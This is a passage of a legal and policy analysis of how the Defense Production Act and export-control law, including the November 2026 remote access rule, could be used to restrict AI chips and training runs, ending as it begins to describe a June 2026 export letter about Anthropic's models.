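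The government could instead order the chips themselves from a designer such as Nvidia, which would have to fill that order before those of private buyers. But the most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which an American priority rating doesn't bind. In the short run, the order would change who received the chips without increasing the number produced.

Either order would slow a developer's training, but neither would set safety requirements. The government would be a customer and would have to pay. It couldn't rent every chip in a cluster just to keep the developer from using them, because the regulations forbid using a rated order to obtain more than the buyer needs. After the 60 days, the developer could resume the same run without having tested the model or satisfied any official that it was safe.

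### Allocation and the civilian market

An allocation can impose much more direct restrictions. The regulations let Commerce reserve part of a company's capacity for expected rated orders, or cap the amount of a material that goes to a particular use. Commerce can also issue a directive requiring a company to stop making a product or stop using a facility for a given purpose. In principle, such a directive could halt a training run.

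The government used allocation during the Korean War to divide aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian manufacturers. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, who found that administrations have barely used allocation since.

Section 101(b) restricts this power. The president can't control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense". He must also find that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without dislocating the market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Under Obama's order, the responsible secretary makes these findings and the president approves them.

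Chips are plainly a "material", but rented computing is more naturally a service, and a data center is a facility. The findings requirement in section 101(b) mentions only materials, so government lawyers could argue that the president may allocate cloud computing without making the findings. That argument would be risky because it would leave the president freer to control an entire service industry than to ration a single material such as copper.

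BIS's regulations further limit allocations to cases where rated orders can't meet the need or would cause a severe and prolonged disruption of the economy. Commerce could amend that rule faster than most agencies could amend theirs, because the Act has its own procedure with a comment period of only 30 days. In urgent circumstances, Commerce can put a temporary rule into effect before taking comments.

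### Chips only for developers that meet safety conditions

The boldest use of Title I for AI safety would be a partial licensing system. The Institute for Law & AI described two versions in its 2024 survey. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met requirements set by BIS, or it could order companies that failed those requirements to prioritize work other than potentially dangerous frontier models. The Institute thought either version was unlikely and would be a more aggressive use of the Act than any before it.

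The Act's text gives the idea some support. The president may allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he deems necessary or appropriate. A requirement to test a model for its ability to help make biological weapons, or to protect its weights from theft, is a condition in the ordinary sense of the word. The Institute also points to guidance from the interagency committee on the Act, which says that officials can use Title I to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could contribute to all of these.

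Closing a business this way also has an old precedent. Congress modeled the Act on wartime laws of 1941 and 1942 that included a power to allocate materials and facilities. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to shut down. The owners sued for compensation, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing. So the power to allocate can be used to close a lawful business for years, as well as to distribute supplies.

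But the Board closed the gold mines because it wanted their miners and machinery for copper and other metals needed for the war. A ban on training an unsafe model would not obviously free anything for defense production. Presidents still use the Act mainly to increase production. In October 2026, for example, Trump said he would invoke it to spend $150 million on increasing gasoline and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

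The findings in section 101(b) cause a similar problem for a safety scheme, because they concern a shortage of supplies for defense. A fear that one buyer might train a dangerous model has nothing to do with whether another buyer can get enough chips. AI chips have often been scarce, but the president would also have to find that the government couldn't meet its defense needs for them without causing hardship in the civilian market. If the Pentagon could get all the chips it wanted by placing rated orders, he would struggle to explain why he needed to ration the rest.

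Experience during the COVID-19 pandemic also suggests a narrow role for Title I. Federal agencies used rated orders to get masks and ventilators made on a government timetable and to speed up supplies for vaccines. The Institute took this as a sign that presidents don't use the full power even in a severe emergency. It wrote that no administration had used allocation since the end of the Cold War, but there has been at least one case. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued an allocation rule that barred exporters from shipping certain masks and gloves abroad until FEMA had decided whether to keep them for domestic use. This is the closest recent example of using Title I to keep goods from willing buyers, but FEMA did it because American hospitals were short of these supplies, not because it distrusted the buyers.

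A permanent system for licensing AI developers would therefore probably fail in court. The phrase "upon such conditions" is more explicit than "regulate", the word the government relied on in the tariff case. But conditions must be attached to an allocation, and a judge could easily decide that Congress meant them to help distribute scarce supplies. Congress also let the president's power to requisition private property lapse in 1953, which makes it harder to argue that he can take control of how every data center is used.

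A more modest measure would have a better chance. In a real shortage, the government might reserve chips for companies that supply models to the military or protect critical infrastructure, and require them to guard those models against theft. The security condition would help the defense program for which the government was allocating the chips. But the condition would have no effect on a developer that already owned enough chips.

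### The threat against Anthropic

The best-known attempt to use Title I on an AI company aimed instead to remove restrictions on a model. Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited using them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

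Hegseth did not make clear exactly what he would order, and the law differs considerably between the possible demands. Rozenshtein considers them in an article published the day after the meeting. The two sides were not arguing about faster access to the service that Anthropic sells to everyone, for which an ordinary rated order would have been enough.

The likelier demand was for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. It could try a rated order, although the regulations let a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Or it could use the allocation power and rely on the phrase "upon such conditions". Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it offered nobody an unrestricted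 Claude. Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government.

An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would have been much harder to defend. The government would have needed the power to make a company create something it doesn't sell. Some agencies believe the Act gives them that power, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares the problem to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The FBI relied on a much vaguer statute than the Defense Production Act, so the Pentagon would have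 been in a stronger position. It would also have faced a First Amendment claim that training a model is a form of expression, a question the courts haven't settled.

Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply with any formal order under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. He also noticed a contradiction in the Pentagon's position, since Hegseth was calling Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain while claiming that the military needed its technology so badly that he might have to compel the company to provide it.

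The government never issued the order, so no court had to decide how far Title I reaches. Anthropic refused the terms, and on February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, while Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Supporters of a safety-based chip allocation still have reason to be wary of the argument Hegseth would have needed. If the president can attach any condition to an allocation, he can require a developer to remove safeguards as well as add them.

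### Agreements among competitors

Section 708 of the Act, which Congress has made permanent, lets competing companies make an agreement that might otherwise violate antitrust law if the government approves it and supervises how they carry it out.

The president, or an official to whom he has delegated the power, must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. The official then consults the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and invites companies to discuss an agreement. The agency running the process must have rules for these meetings, and a government official must chair them. Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsoring official must certify that it is necessary, and the attorney general must find that no agreement with less effect on competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. An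 agreement lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it.

A participant can defend itself in a civil or criminal antitrust case by showing that it was carrying out the approved agreement. The defense doesn't cover side deals between the companies or anything they do for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

The procedure can take a few months or much longer. FEMA held its first public meeting on a pandemic supply agreement in May 2020 and had the agreement in force by August. The Pentagon has moved more slowly on munitions. In June 2026 Trump made the necessary finding and delegated the power to Hegseth, because fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks threatened missile supplies. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for the defense industry, had been working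 on the plan since about September 2025. Trump's memorandum only allowed the Pentagon to start making agreements under which, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*, companies could collaborate in ways that might otherwise count as anticompetitive.

AI developers could use the same procedure to slow down together. Normally, the largest developers would risk antitrust prosecution if they agreed to limit the size of their training runs. The Institute suggested that a section 708 agreement could let them share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, and pause larger runs or agree on a pace for them. For example, each company might promise not to use more than 10^27 operations in a training run until outside testers had examined its previous model. The companies could then wait without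 worrying that another participant was using the delay to get ahead.

The agreement's purpose would again be hard to justify, though less so than an allocation's. The president would have to conclude that slower training would "help provide for the national defense". An administration that regards American AI as a military advantage might well conclude the opposite. One worried about AI-enabled attacks on power grids or hospitals could point out that the Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defense. The attorney general might still ask why the companies had to limit their training when they could share test results and security information without slowing down. Smaller competitors would have good reason to ask too, since an agreed pace could protect the companies already in the lead.

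No company has to sign an agreement under Section 708. A developer could stay out and keep training at full speed, which would put pressure on the others to leave. Foreign developers could do the same. Section 708 removes a legal obstacle for companies that already want to cooperate, so its effect depends on how willing they are.

### The bill to narrow Title I

Congress has been considering H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would make Title I harder to use for AI. The bill would restrict Title I powers to national emergencies declared by the president, natural disasters declared under the main disaster relief law, and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says this could replace much of the president's current discretion.

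In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson, offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defense bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would also delete the words "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so that the president could act only when he deemed it necessary. It would limit control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension, and raise the maximum fine for violating Title I from $10,000 to $100,000.

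If read literally, the emergency requirement in Davidson's amendment would apply mainly to rationing and leave ordinary rated orders alone. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition for using Title I at all, but the amendment puts it in section 101(b), which governs only the general distribution of materials in the civilian market. Even where it applies, a president could satisfy it by declaring a national emergency over AI. The time limit would do more to prevent a permanent chip licensing system, because any such system would have to end after about eighteen months.

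The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688 and reported it to the full House on April 15, 2026. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The defense bill offered another route, but Congress had not finished it by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If H.R. 7688 doesn't pass in some form before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Until then the president keeps the broader powers under the Defense Production Act, which Congress has extended for a short period.

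### The test cases

For the domestic training run, the government can use a rated order to take some of the company's computing capacity if the company rents capacity to others. If the company uses its data center only for its own models, it can refuse the order unless Commerce overrides the exception. Even a successful order would only delay the run. An allocation directive could in theory stop it, but the government would have to persuade a court that the Act covers a prohibition that isn't meant to address a shortage of supplies. A section 708 agreement could lead the company to postpone the run if it chose to join.

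A rated order is most effective against the rented cluster. The cloud company is in the United States, sells the service the government wants, and must serve the government before its foreign customer. The government could have the chips within weeks, but it would need a real use for them, and the customer could move its training to another provider in the United States or abroad.

Title I has little effect on chips already installed in a foreign company's overseas data center. The government could still act on chips that an American designer had not yet delivered, by ordering them for its own programs or, in a shortage, by keeping them in the country, as FEMA did with masks in 2020. Either step might delay the data center's expansion. If there were no shortage, officials would have to use export controls to keep chips from a foreign buyer.

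## Licensing chips and overseas computing under the Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government strong powers over chips bound for other countries. BIS can require a license for a shipment, refuse the license or attach conditions to it, and continue to control the chips after they arrive. The Act is permanent, and the president doesn't have to declare an emergency to use it. But it gives BIS little power over American companies that train models in the United States.

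### What the Act covers

The Act covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. An export takes an item out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within a single foreign country, even if the item stays in place. A Singaporean company that sends Nvidia servers to Malaysia is reexporting them and may need a license from BIS, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American. The Act also covers deemed exports, in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

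Many AI chips made in Taiwan never enter the United States. BIS controls these chips through foreign direct product rules, which apply to foreign-made items produced with certain American technology, software or equipment. According to The National Law Review (2026), BIS still controls such a chip after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. Many other foreign products are not subject to the regulations if their American content is small enough.

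The Act also covers some activities of US persons anywhere in the world, even when they handle no controlled item. These activities mainly involve nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. BIS used this power in October 2022 to restrict US persons' work on advanced chips in China, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes. Training an AI model is not itself a covered activity, but a US person who knowingly helped a foreign customer train a model for designing missiles would probably need a license.

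### Lists, end uses and license conditions

BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a control list that gives each sensitive item a code. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and computers that contain them are 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a license for a listed item depends largely on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important group for chips is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The chip rules usually treat Macau the same way.

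An end-use control adds a license requirement when the exporter knows that someone will use the item for a purpose specified in the regulations. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so the government doesn't have to prove that the exporter was certain.

BIS can also approve a sale on conditions. In January 2026 it changed its policy on certain chips for China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, and the importer must vet its own customers. A cloud company in Shanghai would therefore have to screen its users to get the chips.

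Willful violations of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be $1 billion for a $500 million shipment. Both the criminal fine and the civil penalty are far larger than the fines under the Defense Production Act.

### Why BIS can bind companies within days

Congress exempted BIS's work under the Act from the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS can skip notice and comment without showing good cause. It usually issues an interim final rule. Arguments within the government can still delay a rule for months before companies see it.

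In October 2022, BIS first restricted advanced chips for China, partly according to how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for Chinese customers that communicated more slowly. BIS announced a new rule in response on October 17, 2023, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), and published it on October 25 as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), BIS dropped the communication test and added a limit on "performance density" so that buyers could not get around the rule by using a larger number of smaller chips. BIS also extended the license requirement to dozens more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. The rule took effect on November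 17, a month before the public comment period closed.

BIS used the same procedure for its two largest rules on AI computing since then.

| Rule | Announced | Companies had to comply | Days between | Comments due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 chip rule | October 17, 2023 | November 17, 2023 | 31 | December 18, 2023 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 13, 2025 | May 15, 2025 (main duties) | 122 | May 15, 2025 |
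| Remote access rule | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 3 | January 2027 |

The Act also exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company sued after BIS restricted its access to American goods over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. The company argued that the Act didn't authorize restrictions on human rights grounds. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, and refused to suspend the restriction. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision may help such a challenger less than it helps most others, because it rests on one of the provisions from which BIS is exempt.

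### The AI Diffusion Rule

President Biden's administration issued the most ambitious of these rules a week before he left office. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send advanced chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement for countries that Washington trusted. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, to which exporters could send chips without applying for a license. BIS would presume that it should refuse sales to China and other countries under an arms embargo.

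Most countries fell between these groups. BIS would normally approve their imports up to a national cap through 2027 of 790 million total processing performance (TPP), equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. TPP measures a chip's speed adjusted for numerical precision. A single buyer could also receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

Large cloud companies could avoid the caps by becoming "validated end users", which BIS approved in advance instead of reviewing each shipment. BIS had introduced this status for data centers in October 2024 with *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The Diffusion Rule offered American and allied companies a universal version that let them build anywhere except in countries under an arms embargo. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied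 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country elsewhere. They also had to report to BIS and meet security standards, which would have applied from January 15, 2026, according to JD Supra.

The rule also introduced a license requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to recipients from outside the allied countries, as Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* explains. But a US company could still train any model at home and keep the weights there.

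BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

### Renting the chips instead of buying them

The controls on chip sales had a large gap, because BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it reasoned that a company selling computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

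A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. It could not get around the purchase ban through a foreign subsidiary, because the 2023 rule applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they were located. BIS repeated this in guidance on May 31, 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that there were doubts at the time about whether Chinese AI companies had been able to buy advanced chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) notes that BIS did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

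Data center companies in Southeast Asia met much of the demand for rented chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says sources regularly ranked Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far above what one would expect from their economies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. These are one analyst's estimates, and data centers can also use that capacity for ordinary computing.

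BIS asked Congress to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed a bill to do so from Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, but it has not become law, and BIS has since acted without it.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS released the interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on November 16, 2026. It took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it (The Legal 500, *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*, 2026), although early news reports said it took effect immediately. BIS's announcement described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed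 about issuing the rule.

The rule regulates rented computing mainly by restricting how the chips are used. A new section of the EAR, 744.24, requires a license to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data center that the exporter knows is providing, or will provide, too much computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. The limit is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined speed of the chips available to those companies. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions don't apply.

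TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which gives a TPP of 15,832. At 8-bit precision it is twice as fast but uses half as many bits, so its TPP is the same. Using TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity in BIS's 2024 reporting proposal. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit of 12,000,000. The National Law Review made similar calculations for newer hardware.

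| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia rack with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is far below what developers need for the largest models. At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s would take about a year to complete 10^25 operations and more than a century to complete 10^27. The 2024 reporting proposal for American clusters had a threshold more than 130 times higher. The new limit also doesn't depend on how long the chips are used, so a Chinese company can rent 700 H100s for three years without exceeding it, but not 800 for a weekend.

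BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so companies can't avoid the limit simply by dividing chips among buildings. Data centers are linked if they share work and data as a single system, whether the connection is physical or digital. WilmerHale interprets the limit as applying to the combined access of all restricted companies, so four Chinese customers with 200 H100s each would exceed it. But a Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. Training one large model that way would be difficult, though the company could train several smaller ones or serve existing models to users.

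#### What sellers have to find out

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a seller must obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese or other restricted owners directly or indirectly control any of those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

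A restricted company can't avoid the control by using an intermediary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the control covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a D:5 company, helps to train them or supplies it with models. A chip seller may therefore need to know whether a Japanese customer of a Malaysian data center is working for a company in Beijing. The seller probably has no reliable way to discover this, because the information is two contracts away and the customer may have good reason to keep it secret.

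An exception covers a "commercial recommender system", a tool that only ranks, filters or suggests products or content. A Chinese social media company could use a foreign data center to choose which videos to show people if the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS, but it couldn't use the exception for a system that writes text or generates images.

#### Chips already abroad

The control can also apply to chips that reached a data center before any restricted customer appeared. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. The party responsible for the change needs a license, even if it had no part in the original shipment, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. Sellers that ship without a license must notify recipients that a later prohibited use will need one and specify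 who must obtain it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Data centers already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. That is little time for a case-by-case review.

#### The five added countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers these countries unusually likely routes for diverting chips. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

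The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must then report to BIS every month on the companies involved, the destination, and the type, quantity and TPP of the chips. An American cloud company can therefore expand its data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. Section 744.24 has no such exception, so the American company would still need a license before letting a Chinese customer use 758 H100s there.

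BIS has also warned foreign governments not to tolerate evasion. If a country does, BIS might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower export control status for the country, according to Greenberg Traurig.

### How well the rule fits the Act

BIS's legal authority is strongest when it restricts new shipments. Congress authorized it to control exports by end use, and running a data center for Chinese AI developers is an end use in the ordinary sense.

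BIS's authority over installed chips is less certain. The Act's definition of an in-country transfer helps BIS, because a data center that replaces a Brazilian customer with a Chinese one has arguably changed the end user of its chips. Under BIS's older opinions, however, the customer was only buying a service, which suggests that the data center company was still the user. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule and notes that BIS had supported new legislation, apparently because it thought it needed the power. That support weakens the government's case but does not defeat it, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

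The 90-day deadline is harder to defend. A data center that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2024 hasn't changed their end use or end user, so it is difficult to see what transfer has taken place. WilmerHale notes that BIS didn't identify the prohibition that would require these operators to get a license. Greenberg Traurig says that an operator without a license could face future export restrictions. This practical threat may be the more serious one for many of them, because a data center that can't buy new chips soon falls behind its competitors.

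BIS also says that its 2023 rule, which required a license to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, always covered chips for a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It wants companies that violated the rule under this interpretation to disclose their violations. The interpretation has some merit, because a data center built for one Chinese tenant could reasonably be described as being for that tenant. But when BIS issued the rule, it asked the public how to deal with rented computing, which would have been strange if it had just restricted much of it. The National Law Review predicts that the interpretation will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

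After the *Esquel* decision, a company that sued now to block the rule would probably struggle. It would have a better chance if the government tried to punish it for renting out chips in 2024, because it could argue that BIS had published advice that cloud services were outside the EAR.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

Remote access would matter less if Chinese companies could easily smuggle in the chips themselves. In October 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to illegal exports in a scheme that, according to the Justice Department, involved at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024. That range is too wide to show much about how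 well the controls work.

The best-known recent case, still under investigation, involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that has facilities in Malaysia and provides computing power to Chinese companies. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is "suspected" of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The company says that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Neither report mentions criminal charges.

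The Commerce and Justice departments have published a timeline, which The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) summarizes. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia say they are examining whether servers or chips that passed through Malaysia went somewhere their owners hadn't declared. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before BIS issued the new rule, after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed.

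The Megaspeed case involves two easily confused kinds of conduct. Sending restricted chips to China without a license has been illegal since 2022, but most lawyers believe that renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies was lawful until November 2026. Even if investigators find that Megaspeed only rented out chips, the case will have shown why BIS wanted the new rule. If they find that chips went to China, better customer checks would have helped only if someone had verified the customers' answers. Enforcement also appears slow. More than two years after Commerce opened its investigation, the public still doesn't know whether the chips are where they should be.

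### Using an export license to reach American sites

The Act lets BIS impose license conditions on US persons as well as foreigners. When a company wants a license for its business abroad, BIS might therefore try to make some oversight of the company's data centers at home a condition of the license.

The Diffusion Rule contained a mild version of this. Under the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, certain universal validated end users could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside a list of trusted countries. The total included chips owned by parent companies and subsidiaries. To check the percentage, BIS would have needed to know roughly how many advanced chips the company had worldwide, including in the United States.

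BIS could probably impose broader license conditions if they were clearly connected to the export. Suppose an American developer needs a license for a data center in Saudi Arabia, where it plans to run its newest model. BIS could require the developer to protect the model's weights there, and could reasonably require the same protection in Virginia, because a thief could steal the weights from either place. A condition that the developer get BIS's approval before starting a run of 10^27 operations in Texas would have no similar connection to the chips in Saudi Arabia. A court might find that this condition exceeded the Act, even under the lenient standard in *Esquel*.

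BIS could also put pressure on Nvidia, which depends on export licenses for some of its business. The Texas smuggling case gives BIS a good reason to make chip designers check that American buyers are not reselling chips abroad, and officials would learn something about domestic clusters from those checks. BIS would find it much harder to justify a condition barring Nvidia from supplying an American developer whose models BIS considers unsafe.

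A company can avoid the conditions on an export license by forgoing the license, and a developer that trains and runs its models only in the United States may never need one.

### The test cases

The Act gives the executive little power over a domestic training run. The developer isn't exporting its chips, and the controls on in-country transfers cover only transfers within foreign countries. Importing chips from Taiwan doesn't require an export license from BIS either. If the developer employs foreign engineers, the deemed export rules may require a license before it shows them controlled technology or source code. That could disrupt its work, but the developer could assign the task to American employees and continue the run.

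BIS also has little power over the rented cluster, even if the customer is Chinese. Section 744.24 applies to foreign data centers, and The National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover computing rented from a facility in the United States. A Chinese company might therefore need a licensed data center to use 758 H100s in Malaysia, but could use 10,000 in Virginia without a license. BIS could intervene if the cloud company knew that it was helping a missile program or a foreign military intelligence service. The Diffusion Rule would also have allowed BIS to stop some customers from taking the finished weights of a very large model abroad, but BIS has removed that control. The government has looked to emergency powers instead for routine checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

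BIS's powers over the overseas data center are much greater. Suppose a Malaysian company runs one for customers from Japan, India and China. Each new delivery of advanced chips now needs a license because of the data center's location. If the Chinese customers use more than 12,000,000 TPP, the company's suppliers also need a license under section 744.24. The company needs one too before it moves installed chips to such a use. BIS could refuse these licenses or make them conditional on inspections, stronger security and reports of large training runs.

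The current rule, however, depends on who benefits from the computing, not on how dangerous the model might be. With enough chips, the Japanese customer could train its own model with 10^27 operations and would not have to report it to BIS. If BIS learned of the run and wanted to stop it, it could cut off new chips and restrict further transfers. But it has no way to turn off chips already running in another country, and a court order against a Malaysian company would be difficult to enforce without Malaysia's help.

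## Letters to single companies and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

BIS can also restrict a single company's exports by sending it an "is informed" letter. In AI, BIS had mainly used these letters to restrict chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary sent one to Anthropic about two of its models, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers worldwide, including Americans.

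### How the letters work

Many end-use controls depend on whether the exporter knows that an item will be used for a restricted purpose, such as work on nuclear weapons or missiles, or military intelligence in certain countries. They also apply when BIS "informs" the exporter that there is an unacceptable risk of such use, whatever the exporter knows. BIS doesn't have to publish its evidence or show it to the company. It normally gives notice in a letter signed by a senior official, but it can also do so orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

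The letter to Nvidia of August 26, 2022 covered the A100, then its main AI chip, the coming H100, and any future chip with roughly the same performance. BIS said it was concerned about military use in China and Russia. Five days later, Nvidia told investors that the letter put about $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk. Six weeks after the letter, BIS published a rule that imposed similar limits on the whole industry. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, such letters are often followed by broader rules and usually concern dealings with specific foreign parties. In April 2025 another letter stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a license, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion.

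A company that receives a letter can apply for a license or appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS. The restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. If the company sues, the court applies the standard from the *Esquel* case, which is lenient toward the government, although judges can also hear constitutional claims. A company that needs BIS's approval for other business also has a practical reason not to sue.

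### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards against use in cyberattacks, to the public on June 9, 2026. It offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

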